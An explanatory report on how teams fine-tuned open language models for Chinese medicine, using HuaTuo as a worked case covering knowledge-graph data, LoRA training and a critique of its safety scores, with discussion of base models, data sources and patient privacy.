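# Fine-tuning open language models on Chinese medical knowledge, and judging whether the results are safe

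## Open models, fine-tuning and the case for a Chinese medical model

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Since early 2023, research groups, companies and hospitals, most of them in China, have downloaded such models and trained them further on Chinese medical textbooks, hospital records, databases of drugs and diseases, and conversations between patients and doctors. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs little. The developers hope to build systems that can answer patients in Chinese, draft medical records or suggest diagnoses to busy doctors. Building such a model has proved easier than showing that it is safe to use.

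### What a download contains

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the program combines with its input to work out the next fragment of text. Training adjusts those numbers. Meta released LLaMA, the family on which many early medical models are based, in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. A model is called open-weight if users can download the file containing its weights. They can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their questions, and can train it further. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT instead send their questions to the company's servers and never receive a copy of the weights.

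People who download an open model get the expensive part, its initial training, for free. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, estimated that training their largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end processors. Two months later, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoctorGLM*, adapted a smaller open model, ChatGLM-6B, to Chinese medical dialogue in 13 hours on a single processor of the same type. They spent less than 100 US dollars and estimated that a computer costing about 1,500 dollars could run the adapted model.

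A medical team starts from a base model, and base models differ in the training they have already had. Some have had only pretraining, the first long round of training on general text. These models do little except continue text. Given a question, one may well add three more questions, because web pages often list several together. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) attributes this to the training objective, which is to predict the next fragment of text, not to follow instructions. Other base models are chat models, which have had further training to answer and usually to decline some requests.

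Meta released its next generation in both forms in July 2023, as Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) show how safety training changed the chat model's response to one prompt. When told to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote one, while the later version refused and explained why. They also warn that the plain Llama 2 needs additional safety measures before anyone deploys it.

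A medical model inherits the behaviour its base model learned in training. The first LLaMA had no refusal training, so a medical model built directly on it began with none. DoctorGLM was built on ChatGLM-6B, which had already been trained on human preferences, so medical fine-tuning could weaken what the model had learned from them.

### Three stages of training

*Continued pretraining* carries on with next-fragment prediction, now on raw medical text. From a textbook passage on type 2 diabetes, for instance, the model learns to give "metformin" a high probability at the point where the passage names the usual first drug. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the fragments of the text, which engineers call tokens, training drives down the quantity

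$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses pairs of prompts and answers, such as a parent's message about a feverish child and a doctor's reply for the model to imitate. The formula stays the same, except that the sum runs only over the tokens of the answer, so the model is trained to write the reply but not the question.

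*Training on human preferences* needs people to compare answers. Doctors might rank four replies to the same question about chest pain, and training then shifts the model towards the kind they put first. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the full procedure. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. For a question x, a better answer y_h and a worse answer y_l, its training minimises

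$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_h) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with high scores.

Many medical teams stopped after SFT, the cheapest stage to run. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a Chinese descendant of LLaMA through all three stages, and argued that a model trained with SFT alone tends to memorise answers without acquiring the knowledge behind them. Their raw text included textbooks, health records and clinical reports. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, ranked the model's answers. Where all four answers to a question were wrong, the team wrote in a response admitting ignorance instead, to train the model to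 respond that way when it could not answer correctly.

### Why early LLaMA models served Chinese patients badly

Meta trained the first LLaMA on text that was overwhelmingly English. Two thirds of it came from the English part of a web crawl, and the Wikipedia portion covered 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, which left out Chinese. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used LLaMA's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, to estimate the mix of text the tokenizer was trained on, and put the share of Chinese at 0.0%. The main training data must still have contained a little Chinese, since Cui and colleagues found that LLaMA had a basic understanding of the language, though it wrote it poorly. Llama 2's pretraining text was still only 0.13% Chinese, compared with 89.70% English, and at release Meta had tested the model only in English.

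LLaMA's tokenizer also handled Chinese inefficiently. Its vocabulary held fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and it split each remaining character into three or four byte tokens that had no meaning on their own. Cui and colleagues show a 28-character sentence about artificial intelligence that took 35 tokens, but only 16 after they added Chinese words to the vocabulary. Longer sequences slow the model's answers and leave less room for a patient's history. The problem was probably worse for medical text, because medical terms use many uncommon characters.

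Much of the medical content is local, so better Chinese alone would not have solved the problem. The liver-cancer drug regorafenib, for example, is 瑞格非尼 in Chinese, which imitates the sound of the English name but has no written resemblance to it. Some products have no English counterpart, such as 小儿氨酚黄那敏颗粒, a common cold remedy for children that combines paracetamol and an antihistamine with artificial ox bezoar, a traditional ingredient. Patients in China also often choose the hospital department themselves when they register, so "where should I go with this?" is an everyday medical question there. Answering it requires knowledge of how Chinese hospitals divide the work.

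Guidelines differ as well. The 2016 Chinese guideline on acute tonsillitis in children, which Xiong and colleagues reprinted beside their model's answers, allows traditional remedies for viral cases. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested how reliably models could name the titles of real guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most countries and institutions, but not for the Chinese mainland. This is some evidence that a model's knowledge of guidelines depends on who trained it. The paper's explanation is that Chinese developers had tuned their models better for Chinese guidelines, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The home advantage was also limited, as no model scored above 60% for any region, and a model that can name a guideline may still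 not follow it.

Traditional Chinese medicine may be the widest gap. It has its own diagnoses and its own herbal formulas, which practitioners adjust for each patient, and English sources cover it thinly. Teams are still building specialised models for it. In *Lingdan-V2*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) released their model for download but withheld private clinical data that they considered too sensitive to publish.

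There was plenty of material to fill these gaps. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MedDialog, a collection of doctor-patient conversations with 3.4 million dialogues in Chinese and 260,000 in English.

Much of the pure language problem has since gone away. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages. On one set of medical questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the American company Anthropic, scored 59% in Chinese and 68% in English, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78% and 83%. The older model scored 16% in Wolof, a West African language. The usual starting point has changed too. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), among scientific papers that used only one model family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba,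 made up half of the open-weight choices in 2026. That count covers science in general, but medical teams can choose from the same models, and can now start from one that had plenty of Chinese in its pretraining. The remaining case for a Chinese medical model rests mostly on local drugs, guidelines, hospital routine and traditional practice.

### Three things called safety

People who build and test these models use "safety" to mean at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

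An answer is *clinically unsafe* if someone who acted on it could come to harm because of an error or omission. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used safety in this sense in *HuaTuo (华驼)* when they scored whether an answer could mislead a user into danger, for example by recommending the wrong medicine.

*Refusal behaviour* is whether the model declines to help with harmful or unethical acts, such as writing the scam email or, in a medical setting, forging a sick note.

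*Role limits* restrict what a system may do without a clinician. For example, it might inform a patient but not prescribe. The First Affiliated Hospital of Xiamen University presented its own model in September 2026. 卢 (2026), in *厦大附一联合发布“壹问”通专一体医疗大模型 聚焦病历质控与临床辅助*, reported that the model's output is for medical staff only and does not replace a doctor's judgement. Such a limit lies partly outside the model, because it holds only if the hospital controls who sees the output and the staff check it.

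In an example from the DoctorGLM paper by Xiong and colleagues, a parent asks what else can be done for a child aged four years and seven months who has had a fever of about 39°C for five days. A doctor has diagnosed acute tonsillitis, and a change of medicine has not helped. DoctorGLM recommended the antiviral ribavirin, or a children's cold remedy containing ox bezoar as an alternative, and added that the child could take an antibiotic such as amoxicillin with clavulanic acid. A doctor who marked the answers for the paper objected that the first step is to find out whether the cause is a virus or a bacterium. The doctor also noted that a viral case usually clears up by itself, and that ribavirin is generally for a different infection and may affect a child's growth.

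So DoctorGLM's answer fails on clinical safety. It doesn't fail on refusal, because the model ought to answer a worried parent's question. But it did overstep a sensible role limit by naming prescription drugs to a parent with no clinician in between. ChatGPT's reply to the same message recommended only fluids, rest, fever medicine as the doctor advises, and a return visit if the fever lasted. The marking doctor found that reply too general to help. By contrast, a model that wrote the forged sick note might harm no patient but would still fail on refusal.

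Published scores often combine these properties. The ranking rules that Yang and colleagues gave their annotators group medical accuracy, protection of the patient and refusal on ethical grounds under safety. Meta's risk categories for Llama 2-Chat list unqualified medical advice alongside terrorism and self-harm. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a medical adaptation exists to give medical advice, so its makers have to loosen the restriction on such advice while keeping the rest of the safety training that Touvron and colleagues gave the chat model.

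Weak clinical safety is also a common reason for strictly limiting a model's role. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found considerable potential in the models it tested, but concluded that any near-term use of their prescriptions would require strict physician oversight, and listed invented content among the problems still to solve. The tests used written case descriptions. A live consultation, in which the model has to ask for the information it needs, could well be harder.

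### From ChatDoctor to the models of late 2026

This line of work began in March 2023, when Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 100,000 English conversations between patients and doctors and published the weights. DoctorGLM applied the idea to Chinese in April, using a bilingual base model. The same month, HuaTuo fine-tuned LLaMA on about 8,000 questions and answers generated from a Chinese medical database, and Zhongjing followed in August. By the autumn of 2026, the builders were no longer mainly university groups. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes a growing number of medical institutions developing their own language models. On 23 November, the technology company Ant Group released the weights of LingSante-3.1-flash, a medical model already used in its health app, Afu, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型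 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*, gives its size as 560 billion parameters, about eighty times that of the LLaMA model used for HuaTuo.

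## A worked case: how HuaTuo was built and scored

HuaTuo is small by the standards of late 2026, but Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology in north-east China published enough about it for a reader to follow the project from database entry to safety score. The name refers to Hua Tuo, a physician of the late Han dynasty. Its last character is replaced with one from the Chinese word for alpaca, presumably a reference to the LLaMA family.

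Earlier medical models such as ChatDoctor were trained on conversations between patients and doctors. Wang and colleagues objected that people make mistakes in conversation, so they started from a database of medical facts instead. They sampled entries from the database, used a commercial language model to turn them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA, on those questions and answers.

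### From database entry to training pair

The database is CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. *ClinicalGPT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on another Chinese medical model, gives the example of cough, "symptom of" and pneumonia. According to the paper, people and text-mining software built CMeKG together, and it holds about 62,000 entities (diseases, drugs, symptoms and so on) and 374,000 relations.

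Other versions are in circulation. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a copy that a student downloaded for an undergraduate project, with 140,000 entities and nearly 700,000 relations. In January 2023, three months before HuaTuo appeared, the student added a note that the CMeKG website no longer opened. Wang and colleagues do not say which version they used, so an outsider would have trouble tracing a training answer back to its source.

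Each entry contains everything the graph holds about one thing. The entry for hair loss, for instance, lists related diseases and symptoms, a test of the minerals in the hair, and the hospital departments that deal with it: internal medicine, dermatology, and radiotherapy and chemotherapy. A patient choosing a department in a Chinese hospital needs this kind of local knowledge.

The team passed sampled entries to OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets programs query the company's models, and collected over 8,000 question-and-answer pairs. Answers written by another, usually stronger model are called distilled data. General-purpose training sets at the time also attached an instruction to each example, such as "translate the following sentence into Chinese". Wang and colleagues dropped the instructions because in a medical dialogue every instruction would amount to "answer the following question".

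Their paper includes sample entries and a finished training pair, but doesn't show an entry together with the pair generated from it. The same group's next paper, *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases for Reliable Response* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), gives a complete example, starting from the entry for generalised anxiety disorder. Under "imaging", the entry lists four tests: an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a recording of brain activity, a heart ultrasound and a lung function test. The prompt told the model to combine this knowledge into a question and use it to write the answer. The model asked whether a 20-year-old woman needed an ECG after more than six months of headaches, chest tightness, a rapid heartbeat and constant worry. It answered that an ECG can help doctors understand her symptoms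 but can't diagnose generalised anxiety disorder, and that she should have one if her doctor thinks it necessary.

For that pair, the graph entry supplied only the names of a disorder and a test. OpenAI's model added the patient, her age and symptoms, and the warning about what an ECG can't do. The warning is correct and is the most useful part of the answer, but it rests entirely on what the model had learned elsewhere.

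The finished question-and-answer pair in the HuaTuo paper is about migraine. The question is what treatments are available for a patient who has pain in the head and behind the eyes, hears a continuous rumbling, and has been diagnosed with migraine. The answer divides drug treatment into acute, preventive and "mixed", but names no drugs. It also recommends sleep, less alcohol, no smoking, acupuncture and massage, among other things. Nothing in the answer looks dangerous, but a continuous rumbling is an odd symptom for a migraine, and "mixed" is not a standard third class of migraine treatment. Without the original entry, a reader can't tell whether these details came from the graph or from the API.

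The API could add errors. On 13 April 2023, the month HuaTuo appeared, Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT in English and in Chinese how to treat stones in the bile ducts of the liver. The English answer was reasonable. The Chinese answer suggested dissolving small stones with rifampicin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis and related infections that has no effect on stones. So the group had evidence that ChatGPT was less reliable in Chinese, the language of HuaTuo's training data.

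For ClinicalGPT, Wang, Yang and colleagues used a safer but duller method. They inserted triples from three knowledge graphs into fixed sentence templates, which gave 100,000 pairs. A template can't invent a symptom or a drug, but it copies every mistake in the graph, and the answers contain nothing beyond the triple.

### Two drugs in one entry

Wang and colleagues chose the CMeKG entry for metformin, a diabetes drug, as one of three samples for their paper, but much of that entry describes a different medicine.

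| Field in the entry | Belongs to metformin | Belongs to a tuberculosis tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 格华止 (the brand Glucophage) | 异福片 (rifampicin and isoniazid tablets) |
| Classification | Biguanide | Anti-tuberculosis drug |
| Ingredients | Metformin hydrochloride | Rifampicin and isoniazid, in several strengths |
| Indications | Diabetes, obesity | None |

Rifampicin and isoniazid are standard tuberculosis drugs and do not belong in a metformin tablet. The English translation beside the entry makes the mix-up harder to follow because it gives rifampicin as isoniazid, and isoniazid as pyrazinamide, a third tuberculosis drug.

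The metformin entry probably combines two separate records. Fan and Li (2022), in *Research and Application Progress of Chinese Medical Knowledge Graph*, explain that anyone who merges several sources into one graph must work out which names refer to the same thing and which refer to more than one. They found little research on this step for Chinese medicine, and considered data quality an unsolved problem in graphs that cover all of medicine. They do not discuss CMeKG, so this explanation is a guess.

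The liver cancer entry is odd too, listing degenerative heart-valve disease as a risk factor and sub-Saharan Africa as the only high-incidence region, although rates are also high in East Asia. Three entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole graph, but they show that it was not a clean source of facts, even in the examples the team chose to publish.

An error like the one about metformin could end up in an answer used for training. If the team's sample included the entry, the API would receive the list of ingredients and a request to write a question and answer from it. OpenAI's model might then write a question about what metformin contains and answer that it contains rifampicin and isoniazid. It might also leave the two drugs out, since its training data surely included many correct descriptions of metformin. But a prompt like the one in the later paper pushes the model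 to follow the entry.

Fine-tuning would not correct the mistake, because the training loss measures only how closely the model imitates the training answer, not whether that answer is true. If the answer names rifampicin, training makes the model more likely to name it.

Nobody has shown that this happened. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their sample included the metformin entry, and a single bad pair among 8,000 might have no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour. Searching the pairs for 利福平, the Chinese name of rifampicin, would be a quick first check. Someone with diabetes who took the two tuberculosis drugs instead of metformin would leave the diabetes untreated and risk liver damage, which both drugs can cause.

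A clinician reading the pairs before training would probably have caught such an answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT assess the pairs for their later dataset of 7,449 questions, then had medical experts inspect and correct them. The HuaTuo paper doesn't describe a check like this.

### Training 0.06% of the weights

The HuaTuo paper doesn't explain how the team adjusted LLaMA's weights. That information is in the project's public code repository. According to SourcePulse's *Huatuo-Llama-Med-Chinese by SCIR-HI*, a summary of the repository, the team used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method as a way to avoid retraining all of a large model's weights for every new task. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices:

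$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, a table of numbers that in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W to give the new matrix W'. Training changes only the numbers in A and B.

The rank r limits how complicated the change to W can be. If r were 1, B would be a single column and A a single row, and BA would look like a multiplication table, with every row a multiple of A. Each further unit of rank adds another such table. LoRA is based on the assumption that a useful change to W needs only a few of them. The constant α, fixed before training, scales the update (*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, 2025).

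The project uses a rank of 8 and an α of 16, so the product BA is multiplied by 2. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the same rank for ClinicalGPT but an α of 32, so theirs is multiplied by 4. The HuaTuo team applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. These matrices are part of attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. The query matrix helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value matrix determines what information that token contributes.

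For one matrix, the number of trained weights is the rank times the sum of the inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For HuaTuo this gives

$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

trained weights per matrix, where the full matrix has 16.8 million. Two matrices in each of 32 layers make

$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 32 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

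LLaMA-7B has about 6.74 billion weights, so the team trained a number equal to roughly 0.06% of them.

Most of the saving is in memory. Common training methods keep running averages of past adjustments for every weight they train, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* puts LoRA's memory use at three numbers per trained weight. At four bytes per number, that is about 50 megabytes for HuaTuo's added matrices. Storing three numbers for every weight in LLaMA-7B would take about 81 gigabytes, more than the largest single processor in common use at the time could hold. The frozen weights and the intermediate results of the calculation still have to fit in memory. SourcePulse reports that training in batches of 128 examples took about 40 gigabytes, and that the team expected a 24-gigabyte gaming card to be enough.

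The download is also small. The added matrices, together called an adapter, take up about 17 megabytes at four bytes per number. LLaMA-7B, which users have to obtain separately, takes up more than 13 gigabytes even at two bytes per number.

Freezing the original weights also keeps their weaknesses. HuaTuo began with a model trained on very little Chinese, and Wang and colleagues do not mention adding Chinese words to its vocabulary, which Cui and colleagues did for their model. According to SourcePulse, the team says its LLaMA versions sometimes make errors or repeat themselves. The team blames the small amount of Chinese in LLaMA's training and its own "rough" way of adding the medical knowledge, and recommends a later version built on Huozi, a Chinese base model.

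### Five annotators and a three-point scale

Researchers often score generated text with Bleu or Rouge, formulas that count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These scores are unreliable in medicine, where one wrong word can make the whole answer wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the answer recommending rifampicin for bile-duct stones would still get a high Bleu score, because most of its other words match the reference.

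To evaluate HuaTuo, Wang and colleagues put together a set of questions that might come up in Chinese medical conversations, collected answers from four models, and shuffled them. Five annotators with medical backgrounds then rated the answers as 1 (not acceptable), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (good) on three properties. Safety is whether the answer could mislead the user into danger, usability is how much medical expertise it contains, and smoothness is how well it reads. The team called the scheme SUS, after the initials.

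HuaTuo's competitors were the original LLaMA, Alpaca (a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow general instructions) and ChatGLM-6B, the bilingual model on which DoctorGLM was built. These are the average scores:

| Property | HuaTuo | Alpaca | ChatGLM | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.88 | 2.64 | 2.59 | 2.93 |
| Usability | 2.12 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.21 |
| Smoothness | 2.47 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 1.58 |

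On these figures, LLaMA is the safest model, despite having no medical training and almost no Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its answers, which were often uninformative and simply rephrased the question. If a man with crushing chest pain asks what to do and gets his own question back, the answer recommends no wrong medicine, so an annotator following the definition could give it a 3, even though it doesn't tell him to call an ambulance. The safety score measures harmful content but can miss harmful omissions, which are also part of clinical safety.

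This makes the comparison with LLaMA nearly useless as a test of safety. The comparison with Alpaca and ChatGLM is more informative because both models tried to answer. HuaTuo scored 0.24 points higher than Alpaca on safety and slightly higher on usability, so it did not achieve its safety score by saying less. This is modest evidence in favour of training on medical facts.

An average of 2.88 sounds close to perfect. How reassuring it is depends on which ratings produced it. If u is the share of ratings that were 1 and a is the share that were 2, the average is

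$$3 - 2u - a$$

because each 1 loses two points and each 2 loses one. For HuaTuo, 2u + a must equal 0.12. It could be that 6% of the ratings were "not acceptable" and all the others perfect. It could equally be that none were "not acceptable" and 12% were merely "acceptable". In a service that answers a thousand questions a day, the first case might mean 60 unacceptable answers daily, and the second none at all. The published average fits both, and everything in between.

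Averaging over annotators can also hide how many answers were dangerous. Suppose all five rated every answer, and only one of them spotted each dangerous answer. Then the 6% of ratings that marked an answer as dangerous could come from as many as 30% of the answers. This case is extreme, but something like it is plausible, since only one annotator may know about a particular drug interaction. A short table with the number of 1s, 2s and 3s for each model, and the number of answers that got at least one 1, would have shown whether this happened.

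The paper also omits the number of test questions, the spread of the scores and how far the annotators agreed. Without these, readers can't tell whether the smaller gaps reflect real differences or chance. HuaTuo leads Alpaca by 0.07 points on usability and ChatGLM by 0.06 on smoothness. Suppose there were 100 questions and each answer's score typically fell about 0.6 points from its model's average. Two equally good models would then often differ by 0.08 points by chance. The 0.24-point gap on safety would be harder to explain by chance.

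A small test is also more likely to miss a mistake about one drug, because the mistake lowers the score only if a question involves that drug. If HuaTuo had learned that metformin contains rifampicin, a test without a question about metformin would have missed it.

The group's second paper filled several of these gaps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from their test data and had two medical professionals rate the answers from 1 to 3 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappa was 0.81, which would mean the raters agreed on about nine answers in ten if chance alone would have made them agree half the time.

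The method used to train HuaTuo looked much weaker on this better test. The paper is mainly about knowledge-tuning, in which the model looks up a database entry before it answers, but the group also trained two models of about 7 billion weights on plain question-and-answer pairs for comparison. After fine-tuning, a Chinese version of Alpaca went from 1.78 to 1.80 on helpfulness and from 1.98 to 1.92 on harmlessness. Bloom, a multilingual model, went from 1.82 to 1.81 on helpfulness and from 1.83 to 1.88 on harmlessness. These changes are too small to count as an improvement.

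On the harmlessness scale, a 1 means that the answer contained something harmful, and a 2 means that it contained errors but no harmful ones. An average of 1.92 therefore requires at least 8% of the ratings to be 1s, even if none were 3s. The share of 1s could be as high as 54%.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the base models and questions differed, and the second pair of raters judged answers against the relevant database entry. But the same group used closely related data and a similar method in the second test, reported it more fully, and found almost no benefit. The second test also included ChatGPT, which scored 2.71 for helpfulness and 2.59 for harmlessness, far above either fine-tuned model. The first paper compared HuaTuo only with open models, not with any from OpenAI, whose API was used to generate HuaTuo's training answers.

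Neither test covered refusal of harmful requests, which researchers measured in other medical models later.

### Disclaimers, licences and a new name

In an ethics statement, Wang and colleagues describe HuaTuo as a research project that is not intended to give medical advice, say they can't guarantee the accuracy of its answers, and urge anyone who feels unwell to see a professional. SourcePulse records similar warnings in the repository that a language model generated most of the training data and that nobody should use it for actual diagnosis.

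Someone who finds the model elsewhere may miss all this. SCIR-HI, the institute's health intelligence group, also published an adapter on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its model card, which should tell users what the model is for and how well it works, is 213 bytes long and consists of a licence, three tags, a one-line title and a link to the repository. It includes no intended use, test results or warning.

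The terms of use also conflict. SourcePulse reports that the team strictly prohibits commercial use, but the Hugging Face card lists the Academic Free License, which permits commercial use despite its name. The repository's entry in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists the Apache licence, which also permits it. As of March 2026, the same entry showed that about 4,950 users had bookmarked the project and 500 had made their own copies of the code.

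On the project's GitHub page, SCIR-HI now calls the model BenTsao and gives HuaTuo as the original name. BenTsao comes from 本草, the traditional Chinese term for medicinal substances and the books that describe them. The new name reduces the risk of confusion with HuatuoGPT, a separate medical model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed in Shenzhen (*HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Models To Be a Doctor*, 2023).

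## Choosing the base model, the data and the training stages

HuaTuo started from a base model trained on almost no Chinese text and was fine-tuned in a single round on about 8,000 generated medical answers. Later teams changed the base model, the data and the number of training stages, often all at once, so it is seldom clear which change helped. The evidence is clearest for the choice of base model.

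### A base model that already reads Chinese

A team that chose LLaMA in 2023 first had to deal with its tokenizer. In the example sentence from Cui and colleagues, 28 characters became 35 tokens. LLaMA's vocabulary included 25 of the characters, which took one token each. It lacked the other three (哲, 融 and 叉), so the tokenizer split each into three bytes, with one token per byte. It also added a token to mark the start of the sentence.

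These bytes are hard to learn from because many unrelated characters begin with the same one, as 哲 ("wise") and 叉 ("fork") do. In a medical text, 癫痫 (epilepsy) would probably take six tokens, and its two characters differ in only one byte. Cui and colleagues found that a tokenizer with enough Chinese words produces about half as many tokens, so about twice as much of a patient's history fits in the context window and the answer appears about twice as fast.

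To extend LLaMA's vocabulary, the team trained a second tokenizer with 20,000 entries on Chinese text and merged it with LLaMA's original tokenizer, which had 32,000. After they removed duplicates, 49,953 entries remained. Each token needs an embedding, a row of numbers that represents it inside the model. LLaMA had no rows for the new tokens, so the team added rows at the end of the embedding table, left the old ones in place, and trained the model on 20 GB of general Chinese text (120 GB for a later version).

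This is much more work than fine-tuning HuaTuo was. In the last phase of work on the 7-billion-weight model, Cui and colleagues trained 6.06% of the weights, about a hundred times HuaTuo's share. Nearly all of these were in the two tables the model uses to read and write tokens. The resulting model could handle Chinese but had not yet had any medical training.

Starting with a base model already pretrained on plenty of Chinese saves the work of teaching it the language. *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores for several models on questions from 15 Chinese licensing exams. The first HuatuoGPT, a medical model built on the multilingual Bloomz, scored 28.9%. Two general chat models of similar size with strong Chinese, Baichuan2-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 53.4% and 54.0% without special medical training. Chen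 and colleagues then trained the base version of Baichuan2-7B on medical text and reached 64.5%, but Qwen-14B-Chat, a general model twice the size, scored 65.3%. Some of these exam questions may have been in the general models' pretraining text, which would inflate their scores.

A later model allows a closer comparison. HuatuoGPT-o1, which the same Shenzhen group released in December 2024, came in versions built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* includes scores for both on one set of medical questions:

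| Version | Base model | Chinese | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | Llama 3.1 | 61% | 73% | 56% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Qwen2.5 | 70% | 75% | 44% |

The two versions score almost the same in English. The Qwen version is 9 points ahead in Chinese and 12 behind in Swahili, so each seems to have kept the language strengths of its base. The comparison is imperfect because the group meant the Qwen versions for both Chinese and English and the Llama versions mainly for English. The set also appears to have had only 187 questions, too few to read much into a gap of two or three points.

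Baichuan, a Beijing firm, trained its first medical model, Baichuan-M1, from scratch. Although it has base models of its own, it lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the base for its next medical model, M2.

Builders also choose between the plain and the chat version of a base model. Chen and colleagues used the plain version of Baichuan2, so their model could only learn to refuse harmful requests from the new training data. Yang and colleagues built Zhongjing on Ziya-LLaMA, whose developers had already trained it on human preferences.

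### What each kind of text teaches

The largest source is text scraped from the web. Huatuo-26M, a dataset from the Shenzhen group, holds 26 million question-and-answer pairs from online consultations, knowledge bases and encyclopaedias, according to Zhang and colleagues. The questions are valuable because many are in patients' own words, but the answers are a problem because there are too many to check. Chen and colleagues kept 142,000 of the questions and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write new answers.

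Training on real doctors' conversations with patients teaches a model to ask questions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a patient said only "I have a stomachache". ChatGPT replied with a list of possible causes and general advice, such as rest and a warm compress. A doctor asked where it hurt, how badly and for how long, then about nausea, vomiting and fever, and then what the patient had eaten the night before. When the patient said crayfish, the doctor suggested acute gastroenteritis.

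The doctor's approach is better, but it stops too early. Lower abdominal pain with vomiting that began overnight can also be a sign of appendicitis, and the doctor didn't ask which side hurt or tell the patient when to go to hospital. ChatGPT asked no questions, but it did advise seeing a doctor promptly for persistent vomiting, a high fever or bloody stools. A model that imitates the doctor learns to ask questions, but it also learns to leave out these checks and warnings. Doctors who answer online are also short of time. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on these doctors' conversations with patients, its replies were short and sometimes uninformative, and it followed instructions poorly.

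Distilled answers, written by a stronger model, are fluent and thorough, and a team can generate as many as it can pay for. They also repeat that model's mistakes, such as ChatGPT's recommendation of rifampicin for bile-duct stones. Yang and colleagues blame distilled data for the poor results of DoctorGLM, which their own model beat easily. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two models also differed in base model and training stages.

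There is far more medical research in English than in Chinese, and a language model can translate it cheaply. But a translated answer may recommend a drug under a name that no Chinese pharmacy uses, or follow a foreign guideline. Translation can also swap one drug for another, as it did in the metformin entry.

Textbooks are the most reliable source and cover medicine systematically, but they aren't written as answers to patients' questions. A team can use them for continued pretraining or have another model turn them into questions and answers. Textbooks also supply little text. They made up 20 MB, less than 2%, of the roughly 1.1 GB of raw medical text that Yang and colleagues collected for Zhongjing. Hospital records and reports made up 29%. The largest part, 40%, came from ChatMed, a project that drew partly on ChatGPT's responses, as Chen and colleagues note. Yang and colleagues warned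 against relying on distilled data, but their own corpus probably contained a good deal of it.

### Consent and privacy

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats health information as sensitive. An organisation that relies on consent to train a language model on patients' messages to their doctors needs separate consent for that purpose. The law exempts anonymous data, but only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original. Removing names is not enough if someone could still identify the person with the help of other information.

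Yang and colleagues say they strictly de-identified the conversations they used, but they do not mention asking patients for consent. Their paper includes a dialogue with a patient whose hands and feet had been red and peeling for five months, since a COVID-19 vaccination. The patient had recently started the antibody drug omalizumab and had switched from a traditional remedy, thunder god vine, to methotrexate. If this is a real case, a relative or colleague could probably recognise the patient from these details, even without a name.

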